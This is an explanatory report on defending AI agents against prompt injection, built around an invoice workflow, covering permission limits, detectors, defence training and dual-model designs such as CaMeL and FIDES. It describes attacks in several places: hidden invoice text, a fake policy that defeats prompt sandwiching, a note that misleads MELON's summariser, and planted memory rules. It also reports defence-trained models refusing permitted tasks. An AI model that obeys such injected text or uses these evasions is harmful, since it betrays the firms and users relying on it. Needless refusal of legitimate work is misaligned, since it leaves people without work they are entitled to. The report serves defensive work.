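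Progent doesn't stop attacks that use only the tools and permissions a task needs, such as persuading an agent to pick the attacker's product from several valid options. It also doesn't cover text output. It couldn't have prevented the hidden text in a CV from raising the candidate's score, because the recruiter's model made no tool call.

A low attack success rate also doesn't prove that the rules are tight. If the model ignores an injection, it never requests the harmful call, so the test doesn't show whether the rules would have allowed it. Sharma and colleagues designed Ajar to test this by submitting unneeded calls directly to a defence. One AgentDojo task is to update a rent payment after reading a landlord's notice. The legitimate call and the attacker's call use the same tool, but the attacker's call names a different payment and recipient, so a defence that checks only tool names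 must allow both or block both.

Ajar's leakage score is the share of unneeded calls that a defence allows, weighted by harm. Six example calls for the rent task have a total weight of 36, of which 27 comes from a transfer to the attacker. A defence that blocked only that transfer would score 9/36, or 25%, while one that allowed only that transfer would score 75%.

Sharma and colleagues compared five defences, including Progent. Two of them had leakage scores that differed by less than 0.009, but the one that leaked slightly less completed a share of legitimate tasks 37 percentage points higher. Tight permissions therefore don't have to make an agent much less useful, although another defence scored well partly because it refused calls that its tasks permitted.

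### Fixed steps and open-ended agents

The main difficulty in Noyan's and Progent's tests was predicting what a task would need, and a fixed workflow step largely avoids it. The invoice firm knows in advance that each run will read an invoice, a purchase order and a supplier record, then draft a payment. It can write those permissions once, test them and refuse everything else. If the step requests a new permission during a run, something has probably gone wrong.

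The invoice step was first installed as an agent, although its task was always fixed. Builders often choose an agent because it is quick to set up, and when the task is fixed, they can restrict the agent later without losing anything the task requires. An assistant that answers arbitrary requests from employees is different because a fixed list of tools and permissions would have to cover every request it might receive.

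OWASP describes a trade-off for such assistants between one agent with every permission and many specialised agents with a few each. At a minimum, it recommends giving the most dangerous permissions to separate agents. Another option is to reduce permissions when untrusted text arrives, for instance by disabling outgoing messages once an agent has opened a stranger's email. However, this would prevent the agent from completing its task if the task is to answer that email.

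Agents can also recombine permissions that a builder has split between them. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) therefore proposes checking at the design stage how different agents' permissions might combine. Suppose the invoice firm gives the mail tool to a second agent, which answers suppliers' questions and reads notes left by the invoice step. A hijacked invoice step could write a note asking that agent to email a supplier's bank details to a stranger. The invoice step would still score 5, but the two agents together could again leak data by email.

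### Permissions that vendors make too broad

A firm can only grant the permissions that its software vendors offer, and these are often broader than the task requires. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the design of OAuth scopes causes this problem. A bank can ask a customer to let an agent make transfers, but the usual scope cannot limit the agent to sending $100 to Bob. Finer scopes help only up to a point, because a task may depend on a figure that nobody knows in advance, such as a quarter of the current balance in another account.

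One proposal is for each receiving service to work out from the user's request exactly which call to expect. Services would also sign the figures they return, so that the agent couldn't alter them on the way to another service. In tests, this system accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 calls with altered details, substituted tools or skipped conditions. But every service would have to adopt the scheme and run a language model to interpret requests, so a firm that handles invoices could not introduce it alone. The scheme also needs an unambiguous request from a user, and a workflow that starts when a supplier's email arrives has no user request.

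The firm can instead put a small program between the model and the vendor's service. This program holds the broad credential but offers the model only one narrow function, such as drafting a payment to a supplier on file. OWASP likewise recommends enforcing permissions in a gateway or proxy outside the agent. The broad credential still exists, so the firm must protect the program that holds it.

It may also be unclear which of two permissions is smaller. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. Xu treats one permission as smaller than another if the second allows everything the first does. By this test, 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, had no single smallest set of permissions, compared with 3.2% for Google.

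Either of two Google permissions lets a program read basic information about projects in BigQuery, a database service. One covers 286 operations across 10 services and allows writing. The other is read-only but covers 565 operations across 27 services. A firm worried about damage would choose the read-only permission, while a firm worried about leaks might choose the narrower one, even though it allows writing.

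Vendor ratings don't always distinguish broad permissions from narrow ones. Microsoft gives the same privilege level to two permissions that are each sufficient for one administrative task, although one allows 355 operations and the other 11. Models don't choose permissions reliably either. When Xu had six frontier models choose permissions, 22.1% of their picks were no better than another option on any of four risk measures. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so this percentage doesn't measure how often the problem occurs in real workflows. The result is still a good reason to show the alternatives to whoever approves a permission.

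### Upkeep and lost usefulness

Narrow permissions take work to maintain. OWASP accepts that they can make workflows fail, frustrate users and leave administrators with more to adjust. The burden may be greatest on platforms like n8n, where Tang and colleagues note that non-experts design workflows with limited engineering support for safety. Someone whose workflow stops with a "permission denied" message may grant full access to get it running again. OWASP recommends reviewing agents' permissions on the same schedule as those of staff with privileged accounts. For the invoice step, this means checking four permissions, but a company with hundreds of workflows first needs a list of them.

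Loss of usefulness is a more serious objection when a task's needs vary. In Noyan's test, the combined limits withheld a needed permission from nearly a quarter of tasks, and each of those tasks would have failed or required someone to intervene. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that any evaluation should count these drawbacks, and recommends measuring wrongful refusals, the burden on users and delay as well as the share of attacks prevented.

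Removing the mail tool also means that the invoice step can no longer write to a supplier whose invoice lacks an order number. If 3% of the 2,000 monthly invoices lack one, staff must send 60 emails a month that the model used to write. The firm could recover most of this benefit with a tool that accepts only an invoice's record number and sends a fixed message to the supplier's address on file. A hijacked model could still annoy suppliers with unnecessary requests, but it couldn't enter an address or change the message.

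## Filtering, marking and checking untrusted input

Even with its tools and permissions cut, the invoice step reads whatever strangers write in an invoice, and that text can lead it to draft a wrong payment. The firm can clean or check the text before the model reads it. It can also choose a model trained to ignore instructions in such text.

### Accepting only expected fields

If suppliers submitted invoices through a web form, the firm could require a six-digit order number, a date, a quantity and a price, and reject everything else. A hidden paragraph would then have no field to go in. An invoice also needs some description of the goods, however, and free text weakens this protection, as Noma's attack through Salesforce's lead form showed. Limiting the description to 60 characters would leave little room for a false story about a change of bank, but "price agreed mark as matched" would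 still fit.

Most suppliers send PDFs, so the fields have to be extracted before software can check their format. If the AI step extracts them, the model reads the hidden paragraph before that check. Checking the output afterwards still stops some errors, such as a sentence in a date field. But it doesn't catch a false value in the right format, such as the toner supplier's price of £75 when the price on the order is £60.

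### Removing hidden text

Software can delete text that matches the colour of its background, is too small to read or lies outside the page. It can also turn each page into an image and use character recognition to read it, so that the model receives roughly what a clerk would see. Either method would have removed the white paragraph from the £90 invoice. But character recognition can misread a digit that the PDF stored correctly.

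If the firm instead held every invoice that contains hidden text, it would hold many genuine bills, because scanned PDFs often have an invisible layer of text that makes them searchable.

An attacker can also leave the text visible. The workflow is meant to save people from reading invoices, so they may be no more likely to notice a sentence in small print at the foot of the page than one in white type.

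### Marking outside text

Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed spotlighting in 2024 to help a model distinguish outside text from its instructions. The simplest version puts markers, called delimiters, around the outside text and tells the model not to obey anything between them. Another inserts a symbol between the words. A third encodes the text, for example in Base64, which turns it into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Encoded text looks nothing like the designer's prompt, but the model has to decode it accurately, and a weak model may get amounts and dates wrong.

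Prompt sandwiching is a related method in which the software repeats the task after the outside text, so that the designer's words come last.

Both methods depend on the model treating marked text differently, but Ye and colleagues' probe responded more to a passage's style than to its tags. An attacker also doesn't have to contradict the task. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that defeated prompt sandwiching. The injected text claimed that an access policy required a validation procedure before the user's request could proceed, starting with inviting a stranger to the company's Slack workspace. Repeating the user's request did not help, because the text presented the invitation as part of fulfilling that request.

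### Using a second model to remove instructions

The firm could use a second model to delete any instructions from each invoice before the invoice step reads it. But genuine invoices are full of instructions, such as "pay within 30 days" or "quote this number with your payment", so a cautious model would delete details that the invoice step needs. It might also leave in the toner supplier's false claim that the firm had agreed to a new price, because that claim is a statement and not an instruction.

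The cleaner also reads the hostile text, so an attacker can write a passage aimed at it. Nasr and colleagues used this trick against MELON, a related defence that runs the model twice. The first run carries out the user's request. The second run receives the same outside material but only has to summarise it. If both runs request the same tool calls, MELON flags an injection, on the assumption that the calls came from the material and not from the user. The successful attack included a note telling any automated system summarising the file to disregard the earlier instructions. The harmful calls therefore appeared only in the first run, and MELON found no match.

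### Detecting injected instructions

A detector is a classifier that scores text for signs of injection, so that the software can hold any text that scores above a chosen threshold. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained on harmless text and known attacks. Google offers a proprietary detector called Model Armor. A firm can add a detector without changing its main model. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also holds more genuine invoices.

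Detectors are less reliable on text that resembles normal office correspondence. One message that got past Protect AI's detector stated that a new company policy required staff to log every calendar change by deleting a certain tracking file. Only someone who knows that the company has no such policy could recognise the message as an attack. A detector strict enough to flag it would also flag many real memos.

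Data Sentinel checks untrusted text by giving it to a test model along with an instruction to repeat a secret word and ignore everything else. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably redirected it. Nasr and colleagues got around this test with text that redefined the task. In one case, a model was supposed to sort texts by sentiment, but the injected text described the job as spotting spam, with sentiment as a clue. The toner supplier's note similarly changes what counts as a match.

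An attacker can also spread an attack over several messages. In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that input filters, structured prompts and defensive training each protect only one point in an agent's operation. They planted a false rule in the memory of OpenClaw, an agent that people control through instant messages, and the agent later refused a harmless request because of it. A detector examining only the request would have found nothing wrong. A supplier could attack the invoice firm in a similar way by emailing in March to explain that "reference price" on its bills means the price agreed with purchasing, then sending an April invoice with a reference price of £75.

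### Training models to rank instructions

Several published methods train models to rank instructions by source. StruQ puts instructions and data in separate, delimited parts of the prompt and trains the model on examples in which the data contains an injection. SecAlign uses pairs of responses to train the model to prefer the response that ignores the injection over the one that follows it. Meta SecAlign adds a separate role for outside input.

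This training makes a model less likely to obey an injection, but an attacker can still disguise the injection as a message from a more trusted source. When Nasr and colleagues used an automated attacker against trained models, most of its successful attacks imitated the system's own prompt.

### AgentDojo and its fixed attacks

Researchers often compare these defences on AgentDojo, the benchmark of office tasks with planted instructions that Shi and colleagues used to test Progent. Debenedetti and colleagues released it in 2024 with 97 tasks. Researchers measure how often the agent completes its task and how often the attacker succeeds. They need both figures because an agent that refused every request would stop every attack but complete no tasks.

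On the benchmark's fixed set of attacks, Nasr and colleagues measured attack success rates as low as 1% for spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and Meta SecAlign's developers reported 2%. But a real attacker whose standard message fails can reword it, so a low score on fixed attacks may mean only that the defence stops those particular messages.

### How the defences fared against adaptive attacks

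Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with methods they tuned against each one. Their search program generated candidate messages, scored the results, kept the best and had a language model vary them. They also trained a model to write attacks and held a competition with more than 500 human participants. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

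Ten of the defences concern prompt injection:

| Defence | Method | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks part of the prompt with delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the task after the outside text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer ignoring injections | 96% |
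| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect injections with a classifier | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Detects injections with a classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether text disrupts a secret test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Compares tool calls from two runs | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks, in which users try to get harmful content from a model. Attacks succeeded against them 98% and 100% of the time.

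Each attempt in these figures was a whole search, which could go through many wordings before it found one that worked, so they do not mean that 95 of every 100 malicious emails would get past spotlighting. The search program also received the detectors' confidence scores, which someone emailing invoices to a firm would not see. The human participants had less information, but they produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting, 178 against prompt sandwiching and 123 against detectors at their strictest setting. On a subset of the tests, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded in every scenario.

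The percentages are not a fair ranking of the defences, because the benchmarks and underlying models differed. Some of those models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3, are now old. The gap between 1% and 95% for the same defence on the same benchmark is still too large to ignore. A vendor's detection rate deserves little weight unless the testers could adapt their attacks to the product.

### The cost of defence training

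Training a model to resist injections can also make it worse at ordinary work. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested small open-weight models with and without defence training on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, giving agents ten steps to finish each task. They added attack-like phrases, but no real attacks, to about 30% of tool results. They also recorded whether the model's first response, produced before it saw any tool results, was a valid action.

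| Model | Defence training | Failed at first step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 3.1% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 77.3% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 47.4% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta SecAlign | 5.2% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 2.1% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 76.3% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 46.4% | 1.0% |

Models with StruQ mostly failed by producing malformed actions, while models with SecAlign mostly failed by refusing. When asked to find a quarterly report in a folder, one SecAlign model replied that it could not access files, although it had a tool for listing them. The software treated the refusal as a temporary error and retried, and the model kept refusing until it ran out of steps.

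Llama with StruQ failed at the first step in 77% of tasks but completed 80% of all tasks, so it must often have recovered. The abstract compares a 99% timeout rate for Mistral with SecAlign to a 13% rate for a different model, undefended Llama. Undefended Mistral already timed out on 49.5% of tasks, so SecAlign doubled Mistral's rate.

Meta SecAlign reduced completions by only one percentage point, although the comparison is with a slightly older Llama model. Defence training therefore doesn't have to make an agent much less useful. But adaptive attacks beat Meta SecAlign 96% of the time, so it isn't sufficient protection.

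In a second test, Li and Zhao used 289 hostile prompts and 61 harmless technical documents containing phrases such as "bypass certificate validation". Llama 3 refused 82.7% of the hostile prompts without defence training, but only 37.4% with StruQ and 26.7% with SecAlign. Its refusals of harmless documents rose from zero to 70.5% with StruQ and 24.6% with SecAlign. Li and Zhao conclude that the models had learned to react to keywords rather than to the meaning of an attack. A model with this fault might reject a plumber's invoice for a "bypass valve" but accept the toner supplier's polite note about prices.

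Some of the hostile prompts asked for harmful content, for instance under the pretext of writing a novel, so this test is only indirect evidence about hijacked workflows. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the results may not apply to the much larger models that companies usually buy. The results are still a good reason to run a batch of genuine invoices through a defended model before relying on it.

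### What current models' scores mean

Model developers publish injection results in system cards, the safety documents released with their models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), dated 7 October, includes a section on prompt injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that Sol scored 99.99% for resistance to direct injections and 97.13% for indirect ones. The indirect score is the one relevant to the invoice step. If it is the share of attacks the model resisted, about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded.

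Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios in which the model operated a web browser. This is a strong result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against the earlier Opus 4.8.

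For coding, Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a success rate of 0.41%, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. This rate could be the share of scenarios that an attacker broke within 200 attempts, which would make the model highly resistant. It could also be the share of single attempts that succeeded, in which case an attacker making 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time.

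Google's most favourable outside results are for Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor says FrontierBreach is the only known benchmark on which any attack succeeds against that model. On the same benchmark, attacks succeeded about four times as often against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which is newer than Opus 5. Near-zero attack success rates on a developer's own tests may therefore not carry over to long office tasks with different attacks.

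Older scores are out of date, but they show how much test conditions matter. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

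In Gray Swan's test of the still older Opus 4.5, repeated attempts also made attacks more likely to succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The lower observed rate suggests that some scenarios were much harder to break than others. For a firm that lets strangers send it any number of emails, the rate after many attempts is more informative than the single-attempt rate.

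### A detector for the invoice step

Suppose two of the firm's 2,000 monthly invoices are malicious, and the firm buys a detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly holds 1% of genuine invoices for checking. Each month it would hold about 20 genuine invoices and an average of 1.9 malicious ones, so only about 9% of the held invoices would be attacks. A clerk who needs five minutes to check each one would spend less than two hours a month on them.

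The missed attacks are more serious. The firm receives 24 malicious invoices a year. The chance that the detector catches all of them is 0.95^24, or 29%, so there is a 71% chance that at least one gets through. A detector that caught 99% would reduce this to 21%, and one that caught 99.9% would reduce it to 2.4%.

The 71% is an underestimate if the attacker adapts. The vendor probably measured the 95% catch rate on known attacks. An attacker can buy the same product, or download it if it is public, and revise a message until it passes. If this reduced the catch rate to 50%, the chance of at least one miss would reach 94% after four malicious invoices, or two months. The attacker can also send more than two a month.

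The calculation also assumes that the detector's errors are independent. A detector normally gives the same verdict on the same text, so resending a blocked invoice unchanged achieves nothing. But once a wording has passed, the attacker can reuse it with the same result.

An invoice that passes the detector still has to hijack the model. If 2.4% of attacks do so, the FrontierBreach rate for Gemini 4 Carbon, and the two defences fail independently, 5% × 2.4% = 0.12% of malicious invoices would succeed. The chance of at least one success in a year would be about 3%. At Fable 5.2's rate of 10.0%, that chance would be about 11%. These estimates are probably too low, because text that reads like ordinary business correspondence can both get past a detector and hijack a model. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined.

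### When raising the attacker's cost is enough

Defenders reply that an imperfect filter can still be useful, because each layer makes an attack harder. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who puts the attack success rate at "~0" when three layers work together: Opus 5's own resistance, probes that look for injections, and the Auto Mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Cherny was promoting his company's product, and his figure is for a coding agent rather than an invoice workflow. But Opus 5 is much newer than the models in Nasr and colleagues' study, so their results don't refute him.

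Nasr and colleagues call detectors limited but useful, because they stop some unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks. Their study tested whether each defence could be broken, not how difficult it was to break, so they deliberately gave attackers a lot of computing power. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day doesn't provide real security. But a criminal who sends the same crude email to 10,000 firms won't spend a day attacking one of them, so such a defence is still useful against this kind of attack.

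The argument is weaker when an attacker targets a particular firm and can try repeatedly at little cost. A successful hijack of the invoice step as first installed could divert a £48,000 payment. Even at the optimistic success rate of 0.12%, each malicious email would be worth an average of £57.60 to the attacker, far more than it costs to send.

The firm can change this calculation by reducing the number of attempts an attacker can make. Before the model sees an invoice, ordinary code could check that the invoice quotes an open order number and comes from the email address on record for that order's supplier. A stranger would then have to find an order number and either break into the supplier's mailbox or fake its address. The firm could also block a sender after one confirmed attack, and reject invoices without giving a reason so that attackers learn less from each failure.

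Reducing what an attacker can gain also helps. The trimmed step cannot redirect a payment, so one of the few ways left to take money is to overcharge, as the toner supplier did by £600. At the same success rate, an attempt would be worth 72p on average, and the attacker would have to be an existing supplier whose name and bank account the firm already has on file.

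## Designing the workflow so that untrusted text cannot choose actions

Filters and training make it less likely that hidden text will fool a model. A designer can also assume that some text will get through, and arrange the workflow so that a fooled model can do little harm. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) write in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once a model has read untrusted input, the system must make it impossible for that input to trigger a harmful action. The model's output must not cause harm later either, for instance through a link that leaks data. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with the current kind of language model, so each of their six designs restricts what the agent can do.

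The most restrictive design, the action selector, uses the model only to choose one of several prepared actions for a request. For example, a shop's chatbot might send the customer a link to either their last order or their password settings. The model never receives the data an action returns, so text hidden in that data cannot influence it. The invoice step can't work this way because the model has to read the invoice.

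### Returning only typed fields

A step that has to read outside text can use a model that has no tools and whose output is restricted to certain types of value. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) allows four types: whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false answers and choices from a list that the designer wrote. A second model, which has tools, receives only these values, not the document's text, and chooses the actions.

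They built three agents with and without this separation. In the shopping agent, the reading model turns each product review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. The scheduling agent's reading model turns emails into a list of time slots. The bug-fixing agent's reading model reduces a bug report to a category, file numbers and line numbers.

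| Agent | Tasks completed, ordinary design | Tasks completed, typed fields | Attack success, ordinary design | Attack success, typed fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros mainly confirm that the software enforced the types, because they follow from the design and each agent faced only one fixed attack message. The completion rates are more informative. A meeting time fits into a list of slots without losing information, but a bug report converted to these types loses the explanation a programmer would rely on. Paying an invoice is closer to scheduling because it takes only a few numbers.

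The guarantee that Jacob and colleagues give does not cover false information. A hijacked reading model can still return a wrong value of the right type. In the shopping agent, a malicious review can change only its own scores, and the acting model receives the median across all reviews, which limits the effect of a false score. A workflow that reads the amount from a single invoice has no other values to offset a false one.

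Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the same idea to large numbers of documents. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice, so a malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice but can't affect how the system treats the other files. Giving the invoice firm's model one document at a time would stop the attack in which a supplier explains "reference price" in March and exploits the explanation in April.

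### Fixing the plan before reading

Developers can't write the steps in advance for an assistant that takes requests from employees, but the assistant can choose its steps before it reads any outside text. If an employee asked it to send today's schedule to John Doe, it would commit to reading the calendar and then sending one email to John's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry could not add a step or change the recipient, but it could still change what the email says.

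An injection may also do damage using only the planned actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that commits to using only the commands for finding and moving files. An injection could still make it search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. The toner hijack also needs no extra action, since the invoice step would read the invoice, look up the order and draft a payment in the usual sequence.

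A related design removes text from the prompt once the system has used it. For example, when a customer asks for a quote on a car and adds an instruction to give a huge discount, the system turns the request into a database query, then deletes the customer's words before the model writes the reply.

### A privileged model and a quarantined model

The separation between reading and acting goes back to *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

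Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller stores it under a label such as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2 and displays it to the user, while the privileged model handles only the two labels.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets outside text through undoes the protection. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to extract Bob's address from the meeting notes. Text hidden in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document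 to the attacker, even though its plan hasn't changed.

### How CaMeL tracks the origin of values

The DeepMind researchers built CaMeL to close this gap. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, before the system reads any outside text.
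2. An interpreter runs the program. It calls the tools and sends outside text to a quarantined model, which extracts the values the program needs.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. A value derived from an email keeps the email's tags.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or refuses the call.

In Bob's case, the address came from a file that an outsider might have altered. A policy that lets the assistant send documents only to trusted addresses would stop the call or require the user to approve it.

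The CaMeL paper says the system "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark", the set of office tasks with planted instructions. It also says that prompt injection is not fully solved, because somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and users who must approve many actions may stop reading the requests.

Other researchers have since measured how much work the policies prevent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on the policy checks halves the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completes. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of CaMeL at Amazon on 90 cases in which the attacker alters a value within the task instead of setting a new task. In one, the order record shows that a buyer is due a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence cites an invented policy that raises it to $1,074.99.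 Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time without a defence and 1.3% with CaMeL. But without an attack, CaMeL completed only 13.3% of the tasks, compared with 95.3% for the undefended agent. Part of the low attack rate may therefore come from CaMeL often stopping before it reaches the call the attacker wants to alter. Zhang and colleagues wrote the policies for this test themselves, and looser ones would have let more tasks through.

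Garby and colleagues also found two leaks in CaMeL's tracking. In the first, a program assumes that a customer is rich, then changes that value if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so the interpreter never tags the value as secret, even though it now reveals something about the balance. The program can then send an email that depends on it. The other leak comes from a loop, outside the tracked part of the system, that retries failed programs. By repeating a program and observing whether the policy blocks it, an attacker could learn a secret one bit at a time. These are constructed examples, not actual thefts, but they show that the guarantee covers only what the interpreter tracks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), an earlier analysis for companies, had pointed out the related problem that Python's flexibility makes it hard to give strong guarantees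 about information flow.

Their own agent runs on an interpreter whose tracking they proved sound with the proof checker Lean. The agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on the banking tasks, and it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks. Nikolaou and colleagues instead check CaMeL's program before any tool runs. One of their rules forbids a payment if its recipient or amount derives from untrusted text. The check covers every path through the program, so the system can reject or repair a bad plan without having to undo completed steps.

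### Labels on information in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduces Microsoft's FIDES, which puts two labels on each piece of data. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and the confidentiality label records who may read it. Combined data keeps the restrictions of every source. If Ann, Bea and Carl may read one document and Bea, Carl and Dan may read another, only Bea and Carl may read a summary of both. Under the strictest policy, an agent can take a consequential action only if everything that led to it is trusted, and can send information only to people who may read it.

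In an ordinary agent, one email from a stranger would make the whole conversation untrusted and block every later action. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted values behind variables, much like Willison's labels, while the model can still see the trusted ones. The agent can also ask a quarantined model a question about a hidden value and restrict the type of answer. FIDES ranks types by how much information they can carry, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email but refuse free text. Costa and colleagues reason that a single yes or no is unlikely to deliver an injection. However, the answer can still be false, and the toner supplier would need only a false "yes" to the question of whether its invoice matches the order.

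On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks, and none against FIDES with them. The researchers labelled every field that the benchmark's attacks use as untrusted, so this result shows how well the checks work when the labels are right. A firm has to identify the untrusted fields in its own workflow by tracing what outsiders can write.

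The checks also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Many of the lost banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what the policy is meant to prevent. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing the variables. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%, so current models would probably lose fewer tasks. No model can recover tasks that the policy forbids. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) likewise says that all dual-model designs have no solution for tasks whose required steps are in untrusted data.

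The choice of policy makes a large difference to how many tasks an agent completes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two policies on AgentDojo, both with the benchmark's tool filter. The agent completed 33.2% of tasks under FIDES's policy and 62.5% under a policy based on where data came from. With the tool filter alone, it completed 83.7%.

Later systems try to recover some of the lost work or extend the tracking to new places. When a check blocks a call, *APPA* (2026) searches for a permitted way to continue. *Flowsh* (2026) tracks labels through the commands an agent runs on a computer, which took 25% more time and 55% more tokens in one set of office-style tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) deals with injections that pass from one agent to another, for instance through a shared database. Its system sends instructions and data between agents through separate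 channels, according to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026).

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Most builders won't write an interpreter, but they can use two short rules to find dangerous combinations. The first, from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), warns against combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Copilot had all three in the EchoLeak attack, and so did the invoice step as first installed. Once the firm removes the mail tool and lets ordinary code write payment references, the step can no longer send data out.

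The trifecta is a test for data theft, so it is too loose for a step that handles money. The trimmed step passes the test, yet the toner supplier can still overcharge by £600. The test can also be too strict. A customer-service agent that looks up only the sender's own record and replies to the address on file has all three properties, so it fails the test, even though it can show each customer only what the firm holds about them.

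Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) also covers harmful actions. Under this rule, an agent should do no more than two of three things in a session: process untrustworthy inputs, have access to sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally (reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two*, 2025). If the task needs all three, the agent should work under supervision, such as human approval (Blockchain.News, *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*).

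The trimmed invoice step still has all three properties, because drafting a payment changes the accounting system. The rule therefore covers the toner case, which the trifecta does not. But it doesn't distinguish drafting a £90 payment from sending £48,000, so a firm that followed it literally would have people supervise both.

The rule is too loose in other cases. Meta's diagram labels any two properties "Safe", although Meta claims only that the rule avoids the most serious consequences. A model that scores CVs passes because it doesn't change or send anything, even if a later branch of the workflow rejects candidates based on its score. The rule also counts properties per session, which leaves another gap. One agent could read a stranger's email and save a note, and another could read the note the next day and make a payment. If the second agent's builder treats the note as internal data,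 both agents pass. A builder should apply the rule to the whole workflow and treat any text derived from an outsider's input as untrusted.

### The redesigned invoice step

The invoice firm doesn't need CaMeL or FIDES, because it doesn't need a model to make a plan. Every invoice goes through the same steps, so the firm can write them as ordinary code and use the model only for reading:

1. Code saves the attached invoice and gives that one document to a model without tools.
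2. The model returns a supplier number, a six-digit order number and an amount. Code rejects anything in another format.
3. Code looks up the order and checks that it belongs to that supplier.
4. Code compares the amount with what remains unpaid on the order, and accepts a difference of up to 2% of the order's total.
5. If the checks pass, code takes the bank account from the supplier's record, drafts the payment and writes the reference.
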